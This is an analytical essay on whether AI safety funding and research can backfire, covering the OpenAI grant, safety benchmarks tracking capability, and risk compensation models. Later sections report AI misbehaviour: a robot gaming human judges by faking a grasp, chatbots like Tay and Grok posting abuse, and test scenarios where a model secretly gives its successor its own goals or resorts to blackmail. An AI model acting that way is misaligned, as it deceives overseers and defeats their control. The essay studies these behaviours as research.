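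Critics later charged that the grant to OpenAI had helped start an AI race. A defender who had reread correspondence from the time and spoken to Karnofsky replied that OpenAI already existed and had other donors. Without the grant, the defender argued, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round a little earlier or received more from those donors. The defender saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start.

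This answers the claim that Open Philanthropy created OpenAI, but its money could still have made a difference later. One critic compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. With $100 million, a laboratory has a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough, and another $30 million raises that to 73%. With $1 billion, a breakthrough is almost certain, so another $30 million hardly matters.

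The grant was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI has since reported receiving in donations as a nonprofit, although its founders had announced pledges of $1 billion. The critic's worry is therefore reasonable if OpenAI could not easily have raised the money elsewhere. The defender, who had sat on the board of another AI laboratory, thought it could, because investors had funded that laboratory based on an exciting story and modest milestones.

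Others tried to weigh the speedup against the grant's influence on OpenAI. One supporter said the grant would be an amazingly good trade if it had made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Over 20 years, that speedup is less than two hours, and the supporter conceded that the real one was probably far larger. A sceptic thought that a speedup of 0.1%, or about a week, might outweigh the extra focus on alignment, but was unsure enough that a decent argument could reverse this view.

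The board seat's effect is even harder to evaluate. Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but the defender admitted that it is hard to show what one director changed. In a 2023 interview, Karnofsky said it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place.

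In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. One supporter thought this promise had already justified the grant. But if OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold each year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the total after four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year and was one of four directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner and two of the other three directors left the board. The grant had helped people concerned about safety gain real influence at OpenAI, but that influence did not last beyond the attempt to remove Altman. One of Open Philanthropy's questions for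 renewing the grant was whether its involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become a force for safety. By 2024 there was little public evidence that it had done so in any lasting way.

### Did concern about safety create the leading companies?

The grant money OpenAI received may matter less than the people who went to work there. One of the grant's supporters guessed that people from effective altruism and similar movements had sped up AI by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI. The supporter did not blame the grant for most of this, and noted that other people gave lower estimates. Even Christiano thought the best argument against the movement's record was its members' part in training language models, which he considered a bigger issue than RLHF.

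Guest and colleagues go further back and observe that concern about large-scale risks from AI helped lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The record supports them on the founders' motives:

- **DeepMind (2010).** Shane Legg, one of its three founders, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Early investors included Jaan Tallinn.
- **OpenAI (2015).** Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before.
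- **Anthropic (2021).** Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to start a company that would give safety more weight. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part.

OpenAI was founded partly in response to Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic partly in response to OpenAI. Each time, people worried about who would build advanced AI added another competitor. Tallinn and Moskovitz, who fund much of the safety field, also backed these companies, but as investors rather than through grants.

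Good evidence about the founders' motives does not show how much those motives sped up AI progress. The founders were also ambitious scientists and entrepreneurs, and some of them might have started similar companies without any fear of catastrophe. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 for reasons unrelated to safety. Alec Radford then showed at OpenAI how well a transformer could learn from predicting text. His work was also unrelated to alignment, but OpenAI gave him the place and the computing power to do it.

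These companies probably made AI progress somewhat faster, since together they produced many of its main advances and competed with Google for researchers and money. Any estimate of the speedup is a guess, because nobody can observe what Google would have done without them. The companies also employ many of the people who work on safety, and their founders may have been more careful than whoever would have replaced them.

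The history gives funders more reason to be cautious about backing new AI developers than to avoid safety research in general. A company that promises to build advanced AI more responsibly than its rivals is trying to become the next Anthropic, which a laboratory that studies deception in existing models is unlikely to do.

### The Safetywashing study

If a safety project mostly improves a model's general ability, its results may show this. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything apart from capability. The title is their term for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

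They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

The researchers then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

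ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the two lists rank five models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. ρ ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

The correlation between capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%, and the researchers counted any correlation under 40% as low. They reversed some scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

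| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to like | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
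| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm to others in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability and training compute. A company could improve its scores on these by training a larger model and advertise this as progress on safety. The strength of the correlation also depended on the measure used. On one set of questions, models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because they reward correct answers as well as calibration. A measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

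These figures support the worry about diverted money, since an applicant could promise better "truthfulness" and deliver a generally better model. They don't show that work on truthfulness speeds up AI, because someone might teach an existing model to avoid misconceptions without making the next model any easier to build. Work on resistance to jailbreaks, meanwhile, can speed up AI even though that resistance hardly tracks capability. A bank may buy a chatbot only when outsiders can't easily manipulate it, and the sale helps pay for a more capable successor.

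Ren and colleagues also advised safety researchers to focus on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. This is good advice if the trend continues, though a capability that fixes a problem in tests may not fix it when people try to exploit the model. They further concluded that theoretical work on alignment is counterproductive, but a comparison of benchmark scores falls well short of showing that.

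### What later studies found

The models in the 2024 study are now old, but more recent work supports its main warning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for its main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to scores on other tests meant to measure the same quality. More capable models tended to do worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

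Part of the problem is how researchers build the tests. Benchmarks with the same scoring format resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. One widely used bias test asks who is strong after a passage that mentions only that Maria and John go to the gym. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on this test correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with results on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

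Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and this pattern was distinct from general ability.

Results for AI agents are more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and several outside tests. More knowledgeable models were better at completing ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge was almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance (0.08).

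Those safety figures changed to −0.16 and 0.34 when the researchers included more models, shifts that chance could explain. They had also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks in seven models, but it disappeared with 18. The 2024 study used only 26 chat models, so individual correlations such as 81.2% are probably less precise than they look, although the gap between its highest and lowest results is too large to be due to chance.

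Wang and colleagues also found that models from different companies could differ considerably in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. They could not establish the cause, but training is an obvious candidate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, describes cases in which training for safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than greater capability alone would predict. Funders therefore have reason to pay for such training, and can ask applicants to test it on a fixed model and report changes in both capability and safety.

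## Can safer AI lead developers to take more risk?

Suppose a funder pays for training that makes a model less likely to cause harm without making it more capable. The developer may respond by giving the model more access to customers' computers, or by releasing a more powerful model it would otherwise have withheld. Economists call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. It can happen even if the developer doesn't cut its own safety work, so it is a separate problem from crowding out.

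### Evidence from roads and racetracks

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety devices that the United States had made compulsory in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that more dangerous driving and other changes had cancelled almost all of this benefit. Some of his data suggested that the devices had saved the lives of people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

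In Time magazine, the British geographer John Adams explains the reasoning with the example of a young man driving round a bend. The driver wants to arrive on time and impress his passenger, but he also cares about his new car and perhaps a toddler in the back. A device that makes a crash less harmful gives him less reason to be careful, so he may take the bend faster.

Traffic researchers can express the strength of the response as a number, *f*:

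actual reduction in harm = (1 + *f*) × reduction expected if behaviour stays the same.

Suppose engineers expect a new guardrail to cut deaths by 10%. If *f* is −0.4, deaths fall by only 6%. If *f* is −1, they don't fall, and if it is below −1, they rise.

Later research mostly found weaker responses than Peltzman did. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts reduced total road deaths in the United States, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. A 2019 review of 23 studies of bicycle helmets found that 18 did not support risk compensation, three were mixed and two supported it.

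These studies may miss slow changes, because drivers can take years to learn how safe their cars are. Some compensation must also exist in extreme cases, since people would surely drive more carefully if steering wheels had spikes pointing at their chests.

James Hedlund's 2000 review of injury research helps explain why the results vary. He expected people to compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to take more risk, and nobody tightly controls their behaviour. Racing drivers meet these conditions better than commuters, because driving slightly faster can win a race. Studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, have found particularly strong compensation. Even so, no driver died in NASCAR's national series in the twenty years after it made head-and-neck restraints compulsory in 2001.

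AI developers probably resemble racing drivers more than commuters, because they know what safeguards their models have, can earn a lot by moving faster, and make most release decisions themselves.

### One developer's choice

The economist Philip Trammell works through the decision of a single developer in *Notes on risk compensation*. Let *S* be the amount of safety work that outsiders have done, and *C* the capability of the AI that the developer releases. One version of the model gives humanity a survival probability of exp(−*C*/*S*). If humanity survives, the developer's payoff is *k* + *C*, where *k* is the value it places on life without AI. A catastrophe is worth zero. The developer therefore chooses *C* to maximise

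exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*k* + *C*).

A small increase in *C* raises the payoff by a fraction 1/(*k* + *C*) per unit and lowers survival by a fraction 1/*S* per unit. The developer stops increasing *C* when these fractions are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*, or releases nothing if *S* is smaller than *k*. The table shows the results for *k* = 1, with *C* capped at 3 in the last column.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if *C* cannot exceed 3 |
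|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 86% |

If the developer kept *C* at 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would cut the risk of catastrophe from 39% to 22%. Instead, the risk rises to 53%, equivalent to an *f* of about −1.8 in the traffic formula.

The increase is so large because doubling *S* halves the survival lost with each extra unit of *C*. The developer therefore adds capability until its payoff, *k* + *C*, has doubled from 2 to 4. Since *k* stays at 1, *C* must triple. If *k* were zero, *C* would only double, and survival would stay at 37% however much safety work outsiders did. Survival rises with safety work only if the developer thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe, or if something limits *C*.

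Aviation shows why a limit matters. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, airlines had little to gain from flying them more recklessly, so further improvements made each flight much safer. Trammell expects this U-shaped pattern to be typical. For AI, he thinks compensation may become stronger if future systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks, because developers would have more to gain by taking extra risk as safety improves.

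The result also depends on the kind of safety work. The formula assumes that the work reduces risk by the same proportion at every level of capability. Suppose instead that, starting from *S* = 2, a project halves the risk from the first unit of capability but leaves the risk from further units unchanged. The developer then has no reason to go beyond *C* = 1, and survival rises from 61% to 78%. A project that makes next month's model safer may therefore lead developers to compensate less than one that makes a much more powerful model barely acceptable, although the powerful model may need the work more.

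A commenter on the post doubted that developers and safety researchers have very different preferences, and thought they mostly disagree about how dangerous AI is. Trammell agreed that this could be the larger difference, but replied that the logic still holds if the developer misjudges all risks by the same proportion. For example, a developer that believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they actually have will choose *C* = 2*S* − *k*. If *k* is 1, the chance of survival is 37% when *S* is 1, 22% when it is 2 and 17% when it is 4. These chances are lower than if the developer had judged the safety work correctly, and they still fall as safety work increases.

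Trammell's model shows that a rational developer could respond to safety work by taking enough extra risk to more than cancel its benefit, which many people assume is impossible. He does not claim to know how much extra risk AI developers would actually take.

### Companies in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to take more risk when AI becomes safer. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which companies choose between safety and performance. A safety breakthrough lets each company make the same system with less risk, or a better system with the same risk. A company that fears losing to its rivals may choose the better system, and the rivals then have to do the same.

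This can cancel the whole benefit, as a simplified race shows. Suppose two equal companies compete for a single prize, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. The winner's system is safe with probability exp(−*C*/*S*), as before, and a company gets nothing if it loses or if there is a catastrophe. Each company does best by choosing *C* = *S*/2, so the chance of survival is 61% however much safety work outsiders do. With four companies, each chooses *C* = 3*S*/4 and the chance of survival is 47%.

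These companies are unusually reckless because they think losing is as bad as a catastrophe. A real competitor's fear of losing depends partly on who would win instead. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a related model of two states, therefore makes how far they cut corners depend on the enmity between them, as well as on their relative technical knowledge and how much performance they must give up for safety.

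Modeling Cooperation also considers companies that have reached a performance boundary, where further improvement is prohibitively expensive. These companies can't turn extra safety into performance, so safety improvements always reduce risk. In the two-company race, if *C* cannot exceed 3, survival stays at 61% until *S* reaches 6, then rises to 78% when *S* is 12. So small safety improvements may not reduce risk until companies reach the boundary.

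Safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already going as fast as they can, while more cautious companies could respond to safer AI by speeding up. A funder still shouldn't want companies to be careless, since careless companies start from a much higher risk.

In some versions of the safety-performance model, a safety improvement raises total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice" because it requires two restrictive assumptions. The improvement has to work at every level of performance, and a particular mathematical rule has to determine who wins the race. Trammell's model gets the same result without a race, but it too assumes that the improvement works at every level of performance, and it allows the gains from AI to grow without limit. If either assumption fails, safety work can still lose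 part of its benefit without raising total risk.

Competition doesn't always push companies to cut corners, because customers will sometimes pay more for safety. Parents do so for car seats, and businesses may do so for AI that doesn't leak their data. This incentive helps only with dangers that customers can see and expect to suffer themselves, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers of the company that caused it. Dafoe, who helped develop the model, warns that with models of this kind "one can often generate a counter-intuitive result".

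### A safety rule for only one company

Many AI products involve one company that builds a general model and another that adapts it, for example to answer patients' questions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when a government regulates only one of them.

In the simplest version of their model, the upstream company brings the product to safety level *u*, and the downstream company raises it to a final level *s*. Suppose customers pay 4 for each unit of final safety and the companies split this equally. Each company's costs are the square of the safety it adds, so their profits are

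upstream: 2*s* − *u*²

downstream: 2*s* − (*s* − *u*)².

Without regulation, each company adds one unit, because a second unit would cost more than it brings in. Final safety is 2 and each company earns 3.

Now suppose the government forbids the downstream company from selling anything with a safety level below 1.8. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule gives the upstream company a reason to stop working on safety. If it does nothing, the downstream company must do all 1.8 units itself to sell the product. The upstream company's income falls from 4 to 3.6, but its costs fall from 1 to zero, so its profit rises from 3 to 3.6. The downstream company still makes a small profit, so it stays in business.

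| Minimum safety level | Upstream company adds | Downstream company adds | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for downstream only | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 for downstream only | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 2 for upstream, 4 for downstream | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 for the downstream company makes the product less safe. A lower minimum changes nothing because the upstream company would lose too much income by stopping work. A minimum of 2.5 increases safety, but the upstream company does only enough to keep its partner from giving up.

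In the last row, the government regulates both companies, and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each gains from the other's safety work but has too little reason to do more of its own. Regulation lets them commit to doing more together. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

The example assumes an equal split, but the paper also models the companies bargaining over the split before either invests. A downstream company that foresaw a profit of 0.36 would presumably ask for a larger share. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires for any fixed split that gives both companies something. Their calculations suggest that the harmful range is narrower when the downstream company gets more of the money. They also found the backfiring effect in simulations that included performance. In one, regulating only the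 downstream companies made two out of three products less safe.

One company's safety work is probably harder to replace with another's than it is in the model. A medical software firm can check answers against clinical guidelines, but it may be unable to stop the underlying AI from deceiving people. The AI's developer then can't leave that work to the medical firm if it wants the product to reach the market. The assumption that customers pay for every unit of safety is also doubtful for rare disasters. Still, the model gives a specific reason to regulate the developers of general AI models as well as the firms that apply them.

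### Safe enough for the developer but not for everyone else

In the one-developer model, as *S* increases from 1 to 2 to 4, the developer's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.2 to 1.9, even though survival becomes less likely. The developer accepts the danger because the gains are worth it by its own standards. Other people may reasonably disagree, since they bear the same risk and may get less of the benefit.

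Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley problem", in which safety work does harm by making a system just safe enough for a developer to release. Even a selfish developer would lose by releasing a very unsafe system, so it stays off the market, and a very safe system does little harm when released. Between them is a range in which release benefits the developer but harms society.

The capped version of the model roughly illustrates the valley. Suppose the developer still values life without AI at 1 but the public values it at 10, and both gain equally from capability. When *S* is 1, the developer releases nothing and the public gets 10. The public's expected value falls to 6.7 when *S* is 2 and to 6.1 when *S* is 4. It recovers to 9.6 when *S* is 10 and passes the original 10 when *S* is about 11.4. A research programme that raised *S* from 1 to 4 would therefore harm the public,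 but it would help if it continued until *S* reached 20.

Nobody can tell where a real system sits on a scale like this, so the valley is a poor reason to reject a particular grant. A funder could make matters worse by ending support for research when a system is halfway across the valley. Guest and colleagues recommend letting regulators block releases that are too dangerous for society, for example through licences. They also note that the valley can appear before release, when a company decides whether to start or continue training a model that could be dangerous even inside the company.

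### When a system seems safer than it is

So far we have mostly assumed that the developer knows the risk it is taking. A developer that overestimates a safeguard can do more damage. Suppose *k* is 1 and a new method raises *S* from 2 to 2.5, but the developer believes that *S* is now 4. It chooses *C* = 3, and survival falls from 61% to 30%. If it had understood the method correctly, survival would have fallen only to 55%.

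Guest and colleagues call this a false sense of security and describe several ways it can arise. Developers may misjudge a particular system. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot to grasp objects using people's judgements of what they saw on camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Developers may also miss ways around their safeguards. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after internet users got it to post abuse.

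A safeguard can also work well today and fail on later models. If people see that current chatbots are polite and reliable, they may conclude that AI in general is under control and lose interest in stronger measures. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not use existing training methods to stop its Bing chatbot from misbehaving in 2023. The incident did little damage and made more people aware that developers can't fully control their models. But if Microsoft had used those methods, it might have learned more about their limits, so it is hard to say which would have been better.

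Companies can add to the problem by choosing safety work mainly for its effect on their reputation. Outside testers can correct some of the resulting mistakes, particularly if they report how much danger remains as well as what has improved. A developer can limit the damage by offering a model only through its own servers, because it can then restrict or withdraw the model later, which it can't do once people have downloaded copies.

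### Visible and obscure problems

Leaders can have a false sense of security even when they are right about the problems researchers have studied. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers understand from those they don't see or can't follow. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system with an unsolved problem they understand, but they may release one with serious problems they don't understand. Solving the problems they understand would then lead them to release the system sooner, leaving less time to work on the rest.

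Suppose researchers will solve the visible problems in four years and the obscure ones in six. If companies release the system as soon as the visible problems are solved, people face the obscure ones for two years. A grant that gets the visible problems solved a year sooner extends this to three years. If someone instead persuades leaders that an obscure problem is serious, the leaders will wait for its solution too. Dai therefore considers making an obscure problem visible almost as good as solving it.

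In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai gives examples of obscure problems, such as people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the concentration of power that could follow human-level AI. Another is that AI systems may be too bad at philosophy for people to rely on them for safety research. This problem is obscure partly because it isn't obvious how a company would test for it.

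Dai recognises that researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem before they can work on an obscure one. Christiano made a similar argument for RLHF. One commenter thought the real danger of working on visible problems is that it often makes the obscure ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. Another pointed out that problems usually become visible gradually, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem can help others understand it.

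The most important objection is that leaders may not wait for visible problems to be solved either. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. If leaders routinely ignore problems they understand, Dai's argument is weaker, because solving those problems won't bring release forward by much and making other problems visible won't delay it.

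Some problems are obscure because they are unimportant or badly defined, so funders who follow Dai's advice could also move scarce researchers from urgent work to speculation. The distinction is more useful for comparing proposals on problems that a funder already thinks are serious. If companies will have to solve one of two such problems before they can sell a product, outside money is probably more useful on the other.

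### Careful and reckless companies

Some advocates of policy work make a different case against safety research. They argue that without a law requiring safeguards, careful companies that adopt them slow down and fall behind reckless companies that don't. The gap then grows, because investors favour the leader and its better models speed up its research. On this view, safety research without regulation could make it more likely that the least careful company builds the most powerful AI.

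Whether a safeguard raises the overall risk depends on how much it slows the company that adopts it. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one are equally likely to win the race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company wins and 30% if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 20%. A new safeguard cuts the careful company's risk to 5% but also lowers its chance of winning. If that chance falls to 45%, the overall risk falls to 18.75%. If it falls to 35%, the overall risk rises to 21.25%. In this example, the safeguard raises the overall risk only if the careful company's chance of winning falls below 40%.

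Many safeguards would pass this test because they cost little, and some make products easier to sell. The argument is more persuasive for testing models for a long time before release or refusing profitable contracts. It also supports paying researchers to make existing safeguards cheaper, since reckless companies might then adopt them too.

A funder could try to help the careful company win instead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In this model, a large enough subsidy to one company can make a disaster very unlikely, because the company gets far enough ahead to concentrate on safety. But subsidizing a company that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes everyone less safe.

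One reason is that computing power also improves performance, and more capable systems may be harder to make safe. In one setting that Jensen and colleagues consider, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. Suppose each 1% increase in performance also reduces the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 1.5%. If a company doubles the computing power it uses for both, those odds fall by about 16%, so odds of 9 to 1 become about 7.6 to 1. Making computing slightly cheaper for a slightly more careful company can therefore increase the danger. Jensen and colleagues define a careful company as one that believes safety is expensive, and they warn that the results are less reliable under other definitions.

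### What AI companies have done

Nobody seems to have estimated *f* for an AI company. The available evidence consists mainly of company policies and individual releases.

Safeguards can cause risk compensation only if companies are holding back for safety reasons. One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* thought that companies were not holding back much, and Trammell agreed that this was mostly true at the time but might well change. There were signs of change by May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because it could not rule out that its safety policy required this.

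Policies of this kind explicitly allow a company to release a more dangerous model once it has better safeguards. Both risk compensation and a sensible safety policy would look like this. It is risk compensation if the remaining risk is higher than it would have been if the company had lacked the safeguards and held the model back. Outsiders can't observe what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards.

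In October 2025, Anthropic reported that restricting which files and websites its coding agent could reach had cut the agent's requests for permission by 84% in internal use. Staff could let the agent do more without approving each step because the restrictions made mistakes less harmful. This shows people using extra safety to supervise less, though it doesn't show that total risk rose.

The best evidence on competition is a change OpenAI made to its safety policy in April 2025. The company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included publicly acknowledging the adjustment. This supports the basic assumption of the race models, that one company's caution depends on what its rivals do, but it is little evidence of how outside safety research affects the company or its rivals.

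The evidence on uneven adoption is mixed. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers on safety. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while xAI and Meta received a D and two Chinese companies an F. So companies differ in how many safeguards they adopt. But the three with the best grades were also among the leaders in capability, so caution had not yet made them uncompetitive. This doesn't rule out that caution slowed them, because rich companies can more easily afford safety teams and might have been further ahead without them.

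There is even less evidence for the other mechanisms. Tay and Grok show that companies release faulty systems, but neither case is evidence that safety research made the company overconfident. Testing the effect that Laufer and colleagues describe would require data on what upstream companies spend on safety before and after a rule for their customers comes into force.

Records of release decisions would provide better evidence. After a company adopts a new safeguard, an evaluator could check whether the company releases its next model sooner, offers it to more customers or gives it more freedom to act, and compare the results with those of companies that did not adopt the safeguard. The evaluator would need to wait at least until the next major release, since a company may take many months to respond. The six evaluators to whom Anthropic gave employee-level access in October 2026 could ask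 which models the company postponed and why it changed its plans.

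## Can warnings, campaigns and safety tests do harm?

Some safety money pays for attempts to change public opinion or government policy, and some pays for tests of what models can do. This work can backfire even if it teaches AI companies nothing about building better models. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) covers the main worries, including faster AI development, political polarisation and concentration of power. Schmied estimates a roughly 60% chance that AI safety has done more good than harm so far, but has little confidence in that number. The list contains little data, but events in 2025 and 2026 provide some.

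### Warnings that attract builders

Warnings about AI's dangers also draw attention to its power, which can encourage people to build it. The atomic bomb is a precedent. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb and urging him to speed up American research. The United States had a bomb six years later, and Germany never came close. The letter led only to a small research budget, and a British report in 1941 did more to persuade Washington, but fear of a German bomb motivated both.

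AI has a similar case. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that human-level AI by 2027 was plausible and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He also started an investment fund, which managed more than $1.5 billion by summer 2025. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI, though nobody has shown that the essays led to the recommendation.

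Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who now runs a Washington think tank on technology and security, told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that the government of the United Arab Emirates is, by all accounts, convinced that human-level AI will matter enormously and that more computing power is the way to get it. This belief helps explain the country's interest in huge data centres, but it need not have come from people worried about safety. Companies that sell AI have a commercial reason to encourage it. They also tell American officials that China will supply the Emirates if the United States does not, a claim Toner considers disconnected from what China can make.

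Holden Karnofsky, who arranged Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, thinks worried people have much less influence on the race than critics suppose. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he argued that most developers don't want to slow down because they don't believe in the danger or don't care about it. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his concern stayed away from AI companies. He would like slower progress but thinks their absence would do more harm than good.

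Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company, as he and Wiblin both acknowledge. His argument also concerns what would happen if worried people left now. It has little bearing on whether earlier warnings drew competitors into the field, as the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic suggests they did.

A warning can be worth giving even if it makes a race more likely. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if countries race to build advanced AI and 5% if they don't, and there is a 20% chance of a race. The overall risk is then 7%. If a public warning raises the chance of a race to 40%, the overall risk rises to 9%. But if the warning also leads developers to adopt safeguards that cut the risk by a third in both cases, the overall risk falls to 6%. In this example, the warning does more good than harm if the safeguards cut the risk by more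 than about 22%.

### Stories about bad AI in the training data

A forecast of how AI will behave can also influence AI directly, because companies train models on text from the internet. That text includes science fiction about murderous computers, research on deceptive models and scenarios such as *AI 2027*. A model might learn from this text how AIs behave, then behave that way itself when a company tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

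Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a fairly small language model (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with nearly all discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version, and AI systems behaving well for the other.

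The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one good and one bad. For example, a model designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the rest to test whether the effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

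| Training text | Bad action chosen, situations covered by the documents | Bad action chosen, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. The bad ones raised the rate of bad actions by only 6 percentage points, to 51%, and didn't raise it at all in situations that the documents didn't cover. A model that answered at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the 51% may not reflect much preference for bad actions.

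Removing the discussion of AI cut the rate by 14 to 18 points, which suggests that ordinary text does some harm. But the filter removed all kinds of writing about AI, including text about fictional villains such as HAL 9000. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing warnings by safety researchers, who wrote only a small part of that text.

All four models then went through the same further training to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples now behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But they also found that bad examples added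 near the end of the initial training could do lasting harm.

The results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and most versions had only one training run. The further training didn't include the reinforcement learning that leading companies use for reasoning. Schmied doubts that stories of doom matter much, because they are a small part of the data and companies train models extensively afterwards. The experiment partly supports this, since the bad examples had a small effect that the later training usually reversed. But the good examples still had a large effect after the later training, so that training doesn't erase everything a model has learned.

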